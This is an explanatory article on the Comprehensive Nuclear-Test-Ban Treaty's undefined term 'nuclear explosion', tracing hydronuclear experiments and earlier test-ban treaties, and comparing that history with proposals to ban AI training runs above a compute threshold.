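# The test ban's undefined "nuclear explosion" and proposals to ban large AI training runs

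## What the test ban forbids, and what a training run is

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), or test ban, forbids every nuclear explosion, military or civilian. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996. The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion", and governments have disagreed ever since about whether it forbids the smallest experiments with fissile material (the forms of uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction).

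Since 2023, legislators and researchers have singled out large AI training runs in several laws and proposals. A training run is a long computation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. A few proposals would ban the largest runs altogether. Such a ban raises the question of whether states can prohibit an activity without saying where it begins, and they have thirty years of experience with that question from the test ban. How far that experience applies to AI depends on what each activity physically consists of and whether it has a natural place to draw a line.

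### The words of Article I

The test ban's central obligation is each party's promise not to conduct "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (text reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act*, 1998). Article I also obliges each party to prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and to take no part in other states' explosions. Because of the words "any other", the ban applies whatever the explosion's purpose, so it covers a blast to dig a canal as well as a warhead test.

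Many arms agreements ban objects. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids states to possess chemical weapons, and inspectors can count the shells in a depot and return later to recount them. The test ban instead restricts an activity, setting off nuclear explosions, in order to hold back the development of weapons. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a National Research Council technical review for the US government, notes that a state may maintain and even expand its nuclear capabilities under the treaty as long as it sets off no nuclear explosion. According to the treaty's preamble, states will find it hard to develop new types of weapon or improve old ones without explosions.

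The drawback of that method is that someone can do a little of a forbidden activity, do it slowly, or do the first half and stop. This adds to the difficulty, which bans on objects also face, of deciding whether something belongs to the forbidden kind.

The test ban treaty (CTBT) does not define "nuclear explosion". According to the National Research Council, the term's legal meaning rests on the negotiating history and on mutual understanding among the parties, which leaves room to judge certain activities case by case. The US State Department's published analysis reads Article I as prohibiting only explosions, not every release of nuclear energy, so power reactors and computer models of weapons remain lawful. People often call the CTBT a "zero-yield" treaty, but Dorsey (2010) points out in *The CTBT and Zero Yield*, a talk from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, that the words "zero", "yield"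 and "threshold" do not appear in the treaty. The negotiators left out a numerical limit partly because any limit would have permitted tests below it.

### The treaty's legal standing

The treaty is not in force because all 44 states named in an annex must ratify it first. These are the members of the Geneva negotiating conference that had nuclear power or research reactors, and the treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on 7 July 2026, and 188 states have signed, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) by the CTBTO, the organization preparing the treaty's verification.

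Nine of the 44 ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Russia did so to put itself on the same footing as the United States, which had announced under the first Trump administration that it would not seek ratification, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT"). Ratifications among the 44 states have fallen from 36 in September 2016, according to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2310 (2016)*, to 35 now, although thirteen more states have ratified overall.

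In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state that has signed a treaty from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. Most observers think this rule forbids a signatory of the test ban to test, but Carlson (2019) notes that not everyone agrees. The American announcement about ratification comes close to a clear statement that the country does not intend to join, but the United States has not withdrawn its signature.

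The best evidence for a duty not to test is a joint statement from September 2016, in which five nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed that a nuclear explosion "would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT". The Arms Control Association's *UNSC Reinforces Taboo Against Nuclear Testing* treats the statement as confirmation of a legal commitment. The UN Security Council was more cautious. Its resolution taking note of the statement called on states to keep up their voluntary moratoria, but acknowledged that these lack the permanent and binding effect of a treaty in force. The joint statement is strong evidence of a duty not to conduct a full-scale test, but it does not clarify whether that duty covers a very small one, because the five governments repeated the undefined phrase from Article I.

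There is not yet a body that could settle the meaning of "nuclear explosion". Once in force, the treaty would set up a conference of all parties that could decide any question within the treaty's scope, and a 51-member executive council to take up complaints of non-compliance and requests for on-site inspection. Neither can meet before then. A preparatory commission runs the monitoring network provisionally, and by the CTBTO's count, 307 of the planned 337 facilities are certified.

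### The chain reaction and the line at k = 1

A chain reaction begins when a neutron splits a heavy nucleus. The split, or fission, releases energy and two or three fresh neutrons. Each of these may split another nucleus, escape from the material, or end up in a nucleus that does not split. Physicists sum up the balance in the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Hydronuclear Testing or a Comprehensive Test Ban?*, a paper by a US environmental group from the time of the negotiations, writes it as

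k = νf,

where ν is the average number of neutrons per fission (about 2.5 for uranium-235 and 3 for plutonium-239) and f is the fraction of them that cause a further fission. If k stays constant, a population of N₀ neutrons becomes N₀kⁿ after n generations.

Small differences in k therefore have very large effects. If a million neutrons go through a hundred generations, which takes about a millionth of a second in metal, about 27 neutrons remain when k is 0.9, and there are nearly 14 billion when k is 1.1. Material with k below 1 is subcritical, and its chain reaction dies out. Material with k above 1 is supercritical, and the reaction grows until its heat drives the material apart. A power reactor runs steadily at k = 1, helped by a small share of neutrons that emerge seconds late. A weapons test is over long before those arrive, so for tests k includes only the neutrons that fission releases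 at once.

Chain reactions change in kind at k = 1. A single neutron in a subcritical mass gives rise to an average of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, including itself, before its chain ends. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. The total rises steeply as k approaches 1 but stays finite. Above 1, the formula no longer holds because some chains do not end by themselves. This threshold is a property of the material and would exist without any regulation.

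### The yield scale

Yield, unlike k, is the total energy that nuclear reactions release in a test, usually expressed as the mass of TNT that would release the same amount. One kilogram of TNT corresponds to 4.184 megajoules (MJ). A fission releases about 180 million electronvolts, or 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, by the Natural Resources Defense Council's figure, so a yield of one kilogram takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ fissions, which consume roughly 60 millionths of a gram of plutonium.

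Weapons scientists distinguish experiments partly by where they fall on this scale. In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosive compresses fissile material, but no self-sustaining chain reaction occurs. In a hydronuclear experiment, the explosive brings the material to the critical point or slightly past it, and the nuclear yield stays very small. The name refers to the fissile metal, which flows like a liquid under pressure. In a full-scale test, the chain reaction runs far enough to release energy comparable to a weapon's.

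| Event | Chain reaction | Yield (TNT) | Energy | Fissions, if fission supplies all the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subcritical experiment | k below 1, dies out | a trace | a trace | a trace |
| Hydronuclear experiment, upper end for the Natural Resources Defense Council | k close to 1 | about 2 kg | 8.4 MJ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hydronuclear experiment, upper end for the National Research Council | k above 1 | 100 kg | 418 MJ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
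| One-kiloton test | k well above 1 | 1,000,000 kg | 4.2 million MJ | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| Limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 | k well above 1 | 150,000,000 kg | 628 million MJ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

The 1974 limit is 75 million times as large as two kilograms. Even the label "hydronuclear" has no agreed upper limit, and those given by the two bodies in the table differ by a factor of fifty.

In the diplomacy of the test ban, "zero yield" has come to mean no self-sustaining supercritical chain reaction, however little energy it releases. Dorsey concludes that the phrase is not technically workable and that a threshold exists in practice, because even undisturbed plutonium releases energy. The natural radioactive decay of eight kilograms of it gives off about 17 watts, which in five minutes adds up to more energy than a gram of TNT. His objection is sound if "zero yield" is read literally,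 but it does not apply to the diplomatic meaning, because plutonium can decay without a self-sustaining supercritical reaction.

### Where an explosion begins

The word "explosion" does not have to apply from k = 1. Energy alone cannot determine where it starts to apply, because a gram of sugar holds about as much energy as four grams of TNT, by Dorsey's comparison, and eating sugar is not an explosion. Speed and violence also matter, and both vary by degree.

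A growing chain reaction passes several points at which one might start to call it an explosion. By the Natural Resources Defense Council's figures, a kilogram of plutonium melts completely after absorbing about 0.11 MJ, equivalent to some 27 grams of TNT, and turns to vapor at 1.56 MJ, or about 370 grams. At around 4.2 MJ it holds as much energy as a kilogram of ordinary high explosive. One government could reasonably say that a nuclear explosion starts when the metal vaporizes, another that it starts when the nuclear energy exceeds that of the chemical charge, and a third that it starts only when the device destroys itself as a bomb does. The Council described hydronuclear tests as too weak to explode "like a bomb", but still wanted the treaty to ban them by name. If the treaty had relied only on the everyday sense of "explosion", it might well not have covered such tests.

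The line at k = 1 avoids these choices, but it is not a complete definition. Certain research reactors produce a short pulse of neutrons by exceeding k = 1 for an instant, until the heated fuel expands and shuts the reaction down. The State Department's analysis, as the National Research Council summarizes it, lists experiments with pulsed reactors among the activities that the treaty permits. A ban based only on "k must not exceed 1" would prohibit them. The zero-yield reading therefore also needs an understanding about which devices it applies to.

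Even a precise limit can be impossible to verify from outside. The National Research Council judged in 2012 that, without access to the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya, nobody could determine by physical means whether the experiments there included tests of very low yield.

### What a training run is

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is the computation that sets the parameters. A language model's parameters start as random values. The developer feeds in text split into short pieces called tokens, the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter to make the prediction slightly better. The developer repeats this step until the data or the budget runs out.

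Developers distinguish kinds of training by when they happen and what data they use. Pre-training, the first stage, gives the model general training on a very large body of text and other material. Continued pre-training gives a pre-trained model more training of the same kind, often to add a language or a technical field. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Everything after pre-training is called post-training. Distillation, which can occur at any stage, trains one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the other's abilities at a much lower cost.

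The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary additions and multiplications that the computers perform. A simple formula estimates it:

C = 6ND,

where C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 has a plain origin. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic, which makes four more. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, and it does not cover the attempts that a model produces in reinforcement learning, which need a count of their own.

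DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a convenient example because the company published both numbers. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and its developer pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation takes the active parameters:

C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

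Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure eighteen times as high, so even a simple count of operations needs agreed rules for how to calculate it.

FLOP measures the size of a training run on a continuous scale, roughly as yield does for a nuclear test. Training has no equivalent of k, because no process inside the computers passes from dying out to growing. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP does the same arithmetic as one of 10²⁰, only more of it. If DeepSeek had stopped one token earlier, it would have used about 2.2 × 10¹¹ fewer operations and ended up with practically the same model. Even if a dangerous ability appeared quite suddenly as models grew, the amount of computation at which it appeared would shift with the quality of the data and the efficiency of the algorithm, whereas k = 1 marks the same change in any lump of plutonium.

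The closest thing to a natural boundary is the first change to a parameter, since a computation that changes no parameters uses a model without training it. A zero limit, which would ban all training, would be easy to state, but it would also outlaw training spam filters and the small models students train for homework. Anyone who wants to restrict only large runs therefore has to choose a numerical threshold.

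Training also differs from nuclear testing in that it can be split into stages. A nuclear test ends within a fraction of a second, and ten one-kiloton tests are not equivalent to one ten-kiloton test. A developer can save a model halfway through training and resume a year later, or give the file to another company to continue. DeepSeek could have divided its pre-training into ten stages of 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP each and obtained much the same model. Under a compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the rule's definition of a run would determine whether this counted as one forbidden run or ten permitted ones.

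## Earlier test bans and the first hydronuclear experiments, 1958 to 1990

Decades before they adopted the 1996 test ban, governments had to decide what counts as a nuclear test and when several explosions count as one. During a voluntary halt to testing that began in 1958, American officials secretly approved experiments with nuclear yields below one pound of TNT, on the grounds that these were not weapon tests. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union capped the yield of underground explosions, so they needed rules for adding up the yields of explosions set off close together.

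### A safety problem during the moratorium

The United States suspended testing on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union followed after two more tests that November. The moratorium rested on public announcements, so there was no agreed text to interpret. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, says that officials did not discuss very small experiments at first and had no policy on them. They soon had to make one because newly deployed warheads might have a fault.

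The warheads used boosted primaries. A primary is the fission bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb, and a boosted one contains a little deuterium and tritium, forms of hydrogen that fuse and release extra neutrons. Older weapons mostly kept the fissile material apart from the chemical explosive so that an accident could not assemble a critical mass. This was difficult and sometimes impossible in the smaller boosted designs, so designers tried to make the assembled weapon "one-point safe", meaning it would give no nuclear yield if an accident set off the explosive at any single point. They could not predict with the computers of the time whether a design met this standard. Los Alamos carried out 29 tests of boosted designs in its 1955, 1956 and 1957 series, and more than a third were safety tests.

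In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that the result of a warhead safety test seemed to depend heavily on where the detonation began. A warhead that had passed with the explosive set off at one point might fail if it were set off at another. This cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958, and the military halted some production and restricted how crews handled the weapons. Redesigning the weapons seemed to require nuclear tests, which the moratorium ruled out, and mechanical safety devices were not feasible for some of them.

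Los Alamos proposed a way around this in August 1959. Its staff would fire a weapon's explosive around too little fissile material for any nuclear reaction, then repeat the shot with slightly more each time. They would continue until they detected a chain reaction that multiplied neutrons but stayed subcritical, and would end the series below an agreed maximum energy. They could use these measurements to estimate how the complete weapon would behave in an accident.

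The first experiment took place on 12 January 1960, and eight more followed by 11 February. A second series, with the explosive set off at a different point, ended in mid-March. The crews worked 50 to 100 feet underground, and by April they had answered the most urgent safety questions. The largest yield by then was equivalent to about a thousandth of a pound, or half a gram, of TNT. Later series covered other weapons and the behavior of fissile metals under pressure. Los Alamos ran 35 hydronuclear experiments in all, and only a few reached criticality. The largest, in June 1961, had a yield equivalent to 0.4 pounds, or about 180 grams, of TNT. The Livermore laboratory ran a smaller number at the Nevada Test Site. The program ended when the Soviet Union resumed full-scale testing on 1 September 1961.

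The experiments showed that one deployed weapon needed a safer design. By luck, Los Alamos had already tested that design at full yield, so the military could refit the weapon with confidence. After a B-52 crashed at Palomares in Spain, the explosive in one of the refitted bombs detonated without any nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely without the refit. For another weapon, the experiments identified a safe design, but nobody had tested it, so it had to wait until full testing resumed.

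### How the experiments came not to be "tests"

Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, saw that the experiments might look like a breach of the moratorium. He wrote that his staff had to be confident that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy" and that the president understood it fully. President Eisenhower approved the experiments in September 1959. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of official documents, lists a top-secret memorandum, drafted on 24 September, of a conference with him on one-point safety testing. The government announced nothing but planned to have a statement ready in case it needed one.

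In December John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, assured Eisenhower that no experiment would yield more than one pound. On 29 December Eisenhower said publicly that the United States would continue "laboratory-type experiments" during the suspension. A message to Bradbury dated two days later confirmed the president's approval and classified the experiments as "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

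This reasoning relied on the tiny yields and on the purpose of the work. Herbert Scoville, a well-known opponent of nuclear testing, later accepted the conclusion on the ground that the experiments had no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt point out that some did have a yield, but agree that they were not explosions. They note that nobody had ever officially defined a nuclear explosion, and propose that the fission energy per gram must be at least comparable to that of high explosive, about one kilocalorie. Applied to the fissile material, this standard would make the June 1961 shot an explosion only if it used about 180 grams of metal or less, an implausibly small amount for a criticality experiment. All 35 experiments were permitted under this definition, but it dates from 1987, and Thorn and Westervelt worked for the laboratory that had done the experiments.

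The argument from purpose is weaker. In *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, a paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council, Cochran and Paine (1995) conclude from the Los Alamos record that at least one experiment apparently served to develop a low-yield tactical warhead. Thorn and Westervelt describe the June 1961 shot as a criticality experiment on a modified unboosted weapon and do not mention a safety problem with it. They argue that hydronuclear experiments contribute almost nothing to new boosted weapons, because boosting starts only after considerable fission. Cochran and Paine do not dispute this, but point out that the same measurements can help to design unboosted weapons by showing how fast the chain reaction grows and when best to start it.

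Keeping to McCone's limit also depended partly on predicting yields correctly. Cochran and Paine note that some American safety tests exceeded a limit of four pounds by tens or hundreds of tons. Los Alamos guarded against this by adding material in small steps, and its experiments stayed within the one-pound limit. No other government had a chance to object, because hardly anyone outside the laboratory noticed the program until George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, described it in a memoir in 1976. The Soviet Union also conducted many implosion experiments with yields "under 100 kilograms", according to Russian sources that Cochran and Paine cite, but their dates were still not public by 1995.

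### The 1963 ban by place

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricted nuclear explosions by location. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up testing in the air, under water and in space, where they promised not to conduct "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" (National Archives, *Test Ban Treaty*). Underground explosions remained lawful as long as their radioactive debris stayed within the borders of the country where they took place.

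The three governments had wanted to ban underground tests too, but could not agree on inspections. In December 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev indicated that he might accept two or three inspections a year, according to a history by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Britain and the United States wanted more, and the talks that resumed in January 1963 deadlocked at once. A ban limited to the other three environments needed no inspectors, because countries could detect each other's explosions there from outside.

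The drafters added "or any other nuclear explosion" to cover peaceful nuclear explosions, according to the State Department's analysis of the 1996 treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces in *Article I*. Any such explosion could have military value, and without the added words a state could have tested a weapon and claimed the test was for civil engineering. The phrase therefore made clear that the ban applied whatever an explosion's purpose. Negotiators copied it into the 1996 treaty, where it also had to cover how large an explosion must be to count, although nobody had written it for that.

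The 1963 treaty restricted tests by where they took place, but even that limit was not always clear. Underground tests sometimes released radioactive gas and particles that drifted into other countries. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, found that these releases strained relations between Washington and Moscow, but that an understanding between the two governments spared both public criticism over possible breaches. The size of an explosion hardly mattered under the treaty. The Los Alamos experiments would have been lawful under it whether or not they counted as nuclear explosions, because they took place underground.

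### The 1974 cap on yield

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. The number was a political choice. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that delegations in Moscow wrote the text in five weeks and left a blank for the figure. His American counterpart, Ifft, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the United States leaned towards a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted a lower figure than the Defense Department, and larger tests in Nevada were shaking buildings in Las Vegas. The two leaders settled the number at their summit.

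Weapon designers could not predict yields exactly, so a test planned for just under the limit might exceed it. The Soviet side suggested an understanding about such mistakes, and the two governments agreed on one, which FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* gives in full. Both sides would make every effort to comply, but "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation. Such a breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

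The agreement did not define "slight". Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, learned of the understanding only in 1976, more than a year after an American ambassador had obtained it orally. In a *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé (1976) called it "too loose", warned that it could make compliance hard to monitor, and asked for tighter criteria. The White House chose to keep the margin vague. Scowcroft, in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, instructed the American negotiator not to commit himself to any size of permissible breach. The memorandum also allowed American tests designed to yield up to the full 150 kilotons, but called for measures to make overshoots less likely. If errors in prediction are as likely to be high as low, about half of all tests designed for exactly 150 kilotons will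 exceed that yield.

Measuring the yields of the other side's tests caused a longer dispute. American seismologists recorded Soviet explosions from thousands of kilometers away and had to convert the strength of the ground motion into kilotons, which dep
ends on the rock, its water content and the path of the waves. The Soviet test site in Kazakhstan had harder rock than Nevada and absorbed less of the blast, so an explosion there produced a stronger signal than one of equal yield in Nevada. An analyst who allowed too little for this difference would overestimate Soviet yields.

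Accusations of Soviet cheating began to appear in the American press, and government scientists could not refute them. Yield estimates were so uncertain that the same data could support a figure above or below 150 kilotons. British seismologists corrected better for the rock and estimated lower yields, which specialists accepted as more accurate after years of argument. Ifft, writing long after the Soviet Union collapsed, still did not know whether it had ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States had done so by accident.

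The treaty required each side to give the other the true yields and locations of some past tests, along with the geology of its test sites, which would have helped seismologists calibrate their conversions. But the exchange depended on ratification, which the charges of cheating made harder. Both governments observed the limit from 1976 without the data they had agreed were needed to check compliance.

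They solved the problem by measuring yields at the test site. In the American method, CORRTEX, technicians lower a cable into a hole drilled beside the one that holds the bomb. As the shock wave rises, it crushes the cable, and the rate of crushing shows the wave's speed. Near a nuclear explosion, that speed depends on the yield. Soviet scientists monitored a test in Nevada in August 1988, and Americans monitored one in Kazakhstan the next month. New protocols to the treaties on weapon tests and peaceful nuclear explosions followed in June 1990, and both treaties entered into force that December.

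### Defining and counting explosions

Peaceful nuclear explosions threatened to undermine the 1974 limit. According to the State Department's narrative on the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, a device for peaceful use uses essentially the same technology as a weapon. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its program, which eventually included 124 explosions, and was considering a chain of large blasts to excavate a canal.

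The two governments classified explosions by location so that they would not have to judge intent. Each declared its weapon test sites, and any explosion inside one counted as a weapon test. Explosions anywhere else counted as peaceful and came under a separate treaty, signed in 1976. To close a loophole, the governments specified in an agreed statement that developmental testing of a nuclear explosive was not a peaceful application and had to take place at a weapon test site.

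A canal requires many explosions at almost the same time, so the 1976 treaty needed a rule for counting them. It defines "explosion" as "any individual or group underground nuclear explosion for peaceful purposes" (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library text). Two or more shots count as a group if each follows the last within five seconds and straight lines of at most 40 kilometers each can link all their positions. No single explosion may exceed 150 kilotons, alone or in a group. A group's total yield may exceed 150 kilotons only if the other side can identify and measure each shot, and it may not exceed 1.5 megatons.

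Because both limits apply between neighboring explosions, a group can be very large. Ten explosions of 150 kilotons in a line, 40 kilometers and five seconds apart, would form one group that stretched 360 kilometers, lasted 45 seconds and used up the whole 1,500-kiloton allowance. If the operator waited six seconds after the fifth explosion, they would form two groups of 750 kilotons each, and each group would have room for five more explosions of the same size.

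The 1990 protocol to the threshold treaty set a much narrower rule for weapon tests. It defined an explosion as the release of nuclear energy from an explosive canister, the container around one or more nuclear explosives. Several explosions counted as one test, with their yields added together, if they took place within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometers across. Two 100-kiloton shots side by side would therefore break the 150-kiloton limit if fired simultaneously, but would be two lawful tests if fired a second apart.

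### The lower boundary

These rules suited large explosions that the parties had announced in advance. Under the 1990 protocol to the peaceful-explosions treaty, a party had to give at least 180 days' notice before it began to put in place any explosive of more than 35 kilotons. The notice had to include the yield, the location and the number of devices. Inspectors then had the right to attend, and above 50 kilotons they could instead measure the yield from the shock wave. The parties could apply these provisions without defining an explosion, because the party carrying one out had already announced it.

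The definitions did not make clear whether very small events counted as explosions. The 1976 treaty defined "explosion" as a kind of nuclear explosion and "explosive" as a device that produces one, which helps to count explosions but not to recognize the smallest. The threshold protocol referred to a release of nuclear energy without setting a minimum, so a literal reader could apply it to a hydronuclear experiment in a container of nuclear explosive. This mattered little in practice because the threshold treaty allowed underground tests of up to 150 kilotons. Inspection rights began only at 35 kilotons, nearly 200 million times the largest yield of the Los Alamos experiments.

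In the late 1970s, President Carter's administration was negotiating a complete test ban with Britain and the Soviet Union, and American officials found that such a ban would make the lower boundary of what counted as a nuclear explosion important. Thorn and Westervelt describe interminable debate inside the US government over which experiments to allow. Officials decided that hydronuclear experiments should continue underground in Nevada, with a yield limit of 100 pounds. That was a hundred times the maximum McCone had promised Eisenhower and 250 times the largest yield Los Alamos had produced. President Reagan cancelled the talks, and the limit never entered a treaty. Governments proposed other limits in the 1990s.

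## The Geneva negotiations: zero yield without a definition, 1994 to 1996

Negotiations for a complete test ban opened on 25 January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that then had 38 member states and decided by consensus. The hardest early question was which tests the treaty would prohibit. The United States, Russia, Britain and France at first sought to allow small weapon tests. By May 1996 they and China had all publicly accepted a ban on weapon tests of any yield, but the five did not write a definition of "nuclear explosion".

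### The allowances that the nuclear powers wanted

The five nuclear powers discussed among themselves which tests to permit, under the heading "activities not prohibited", while most other delegations waited for the result. Johnson (2009) reports in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks, that the United States, Russia, Britain and France at first avoided a definition because the ambiguity would let them continue low-yield tests. They could not agree on how large those tests should be allowed to be.

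| State | Allowance it sought (TNT) | Multiple of the American figure | Other demands on scope or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg (4 lb) | 1 | An easy exit from the treaty after ten years, dropped in January 1995 |
| Britain | about 45 kg | 25 | Safety tests in "exceptional circumstances", dropped in April 1995 |
| Russia | 10 tons | 5,600 | A ban that listed the prohibited environments, as in 1963 |
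| France | 100 to 300 tons | 56,000 to 167,000 | A safety test every five or ten years, dropped in April 1995 |
| China | officially none; perhaps 500 tons if the others insisted on a limit | up to 278,000 | A right to peaceful nuclear explosions |

No government presented these figures openly at the conference. Johnson cites a Chinese study and an interview with the British ambassador, Michael Weston. ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), a report from a consortium of British research groups, gives 40 to 50 kilograms for Britain and "at least" 10 tons for Russia, whereas Johnson gives 10 tons as the upper limit. Johnson covered the talks for ACRONYM, so the close match between the two sources is not independent confirmation.

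The American figure came from the one-point safety standard, which required that an accident have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms. The Clinton administration had considered a one-kiloton limit in 1993, but decided to support a "comprehensive" ban and count any yield up to 1.8 kilograms as zero. It described this allowance as a margin for error, not a threshold.

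According to ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the other powers disliked the figure because they believed American laboratories could learn a good deal about weapon design from such small tests. The other powers had less advanced equipment, so they needed larger explosions to learn as much. France also lacked reliable computer simulations to replace its tests. Any number would therefore have favored some states over others, which made it hard to agree on one.

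China stayed out of the bargaining over numbers. Its draft prohibited "any nuclear-weapon test explosion of any form which releases nuclear energy", and its delegates asked for precise definitions so that more advanced states could not exploit loopholes. In a 1995 report, ACRONYM judged that China mainly wanted to block a limit of a few kilograms, which would have benefited only the United States. The Chinese wording covered only weapon tests, so it would have allowed the peaceful explosions that China wanted to keep.

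Russia preferred to list the environments in which explosions would be banned, but a list could also leave a gap. A Russian adviser to an anti-testing movement warned campaigners that a lawyer might argue that a blast inside a sealed building was neither underground nor in the atmosphere.

The powers that wanted small tests might have succeeded if they had agreed on a figure early. According to ACRONYM's 1996 report, some non-nuclear states were at first ready to overlook hydronuclear experiments at extremely low yields if all five powers agreed. The treaty could then have had its present wording and an unwritten yield limit of a few kilograms.

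### Proposals to ban more than explosions

On 11 May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, extended the treaty indefinitely and called on the nuclear powers to show "utmost restraint" in testing. China set off a nuclear explosion four days later, and on 13 June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests. Many non-nuclear governments felt betrayed and no longer wanted to let the five nuclear powers decide the scope of the ban.

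The chairman of the working group on legal questions, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, called an open meeting on scope for 27 June. Indonesia proposed to prohibit every nuclear weapon test, explosive or not, and meant this to cover laboratory work and computer simulation. Most delegations thought this went beyond the purpose of a test ban. Some also feared that enforcing it would require intrusive and expensive laboratory inspections.

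India tried to define what the treaty would prohibit. Its draft would have banned, as well as nuclear explosions, "any release of nuclear energy" from assembling or compressing fissile or fusion material, whether by chemical explosive "or other means". The idea came from the Natural Resources Defense Council, whose version covered only assembly or compression by chemical high explosive. By adding "or other means", India extended the ban to laser fusion, in which lasers compress a small pellet of fuel.

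Delegations immediately disagreed about what the Indian draft meant. Johnson writes that it would have permitted peaceful nuclear explosions. ACRONYM's 1995 report notes that some negotiators feared this, but concludes that the clause on energy release would have prohibited them. The report's reading fits the draft's wording better, since a device for digging a canal also compresses fissile material with chemical explosive. The draft also obliged governments to prevent explosions in places beyond their jurisdiction or control, which they could not do. India offered to revise the draft, but Western delegations did not take up the offer.

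Other states wanted to stop tests before they happened. Germany and Sweden proposed banning preparations for an explosion, and Iran wanted the test sites closed. The United States replied that its test site was also a research laboratory. Opponents of the German and Swedish proposal argued that inspectors would struggle to tell preparations from legitimate work, so a ban on preparations would have needed its own definition.

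### The JASON report and the American decision

The Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing for a much higher limit of 500 tons. Defense Secretary William Perry acknowledged on 18 June that the administration was considering yields from zero to "several hundred tons". Robert Bell, a White House arms control official, saw 500 tons as a way to end the dispute among the five powers. The Energy Department and the US arms control agency opposed the 500-ton limit.

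A limit of that size would have allowed useful weapons work. Cochran and Paine, whom Johnson quotes, found that tests of 100 to 200 tons could show whether fusion was starting in a boosted primary, so designers could have partly checked a new hydrogen bomb without a full-scale test. American campaigners added that half a kiloton was enough to test complete low-yield warheads.

Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, to assess the value of such tests. The panel of 14, chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, included former weapon scientists. It concluded that explosions below one kiloton would be only marginally useful for ensuring that existing weapons were safe, in a report that became public on 4 August 1995 during a Senate debate on testing. The panel also recommended more money for other weapons research. This helped divide the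 laboratories, because some of their scientists wanted to keep testing while others stood to gain from the research that would replace it.

The two accounts of the decision give the report different weight. ACRONYM wrote in 1996 that the report's findings, combined with public anger at the French tests, convinced President Clinton. Looking back in 2009, Johnson thinks O'Leary chose mainly because she believed a test ban had to be credible, and used the scientific findings to defend her choice. Johnson credits Clinton's decision mostly to public protest, but she had campaigned for a test ban herself.

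The deadlock among the five powers explains, more fully than protest or the JASON report, why Clinton gave up the 1.8 kilograms as well. China refused to accept that amount as zero and the others wanted more, so the administration had to choose between a real zero and a much higher limit. JASON had weakened the technical case for the higher limit, and non-nuclear states had made clear they would not accept it.

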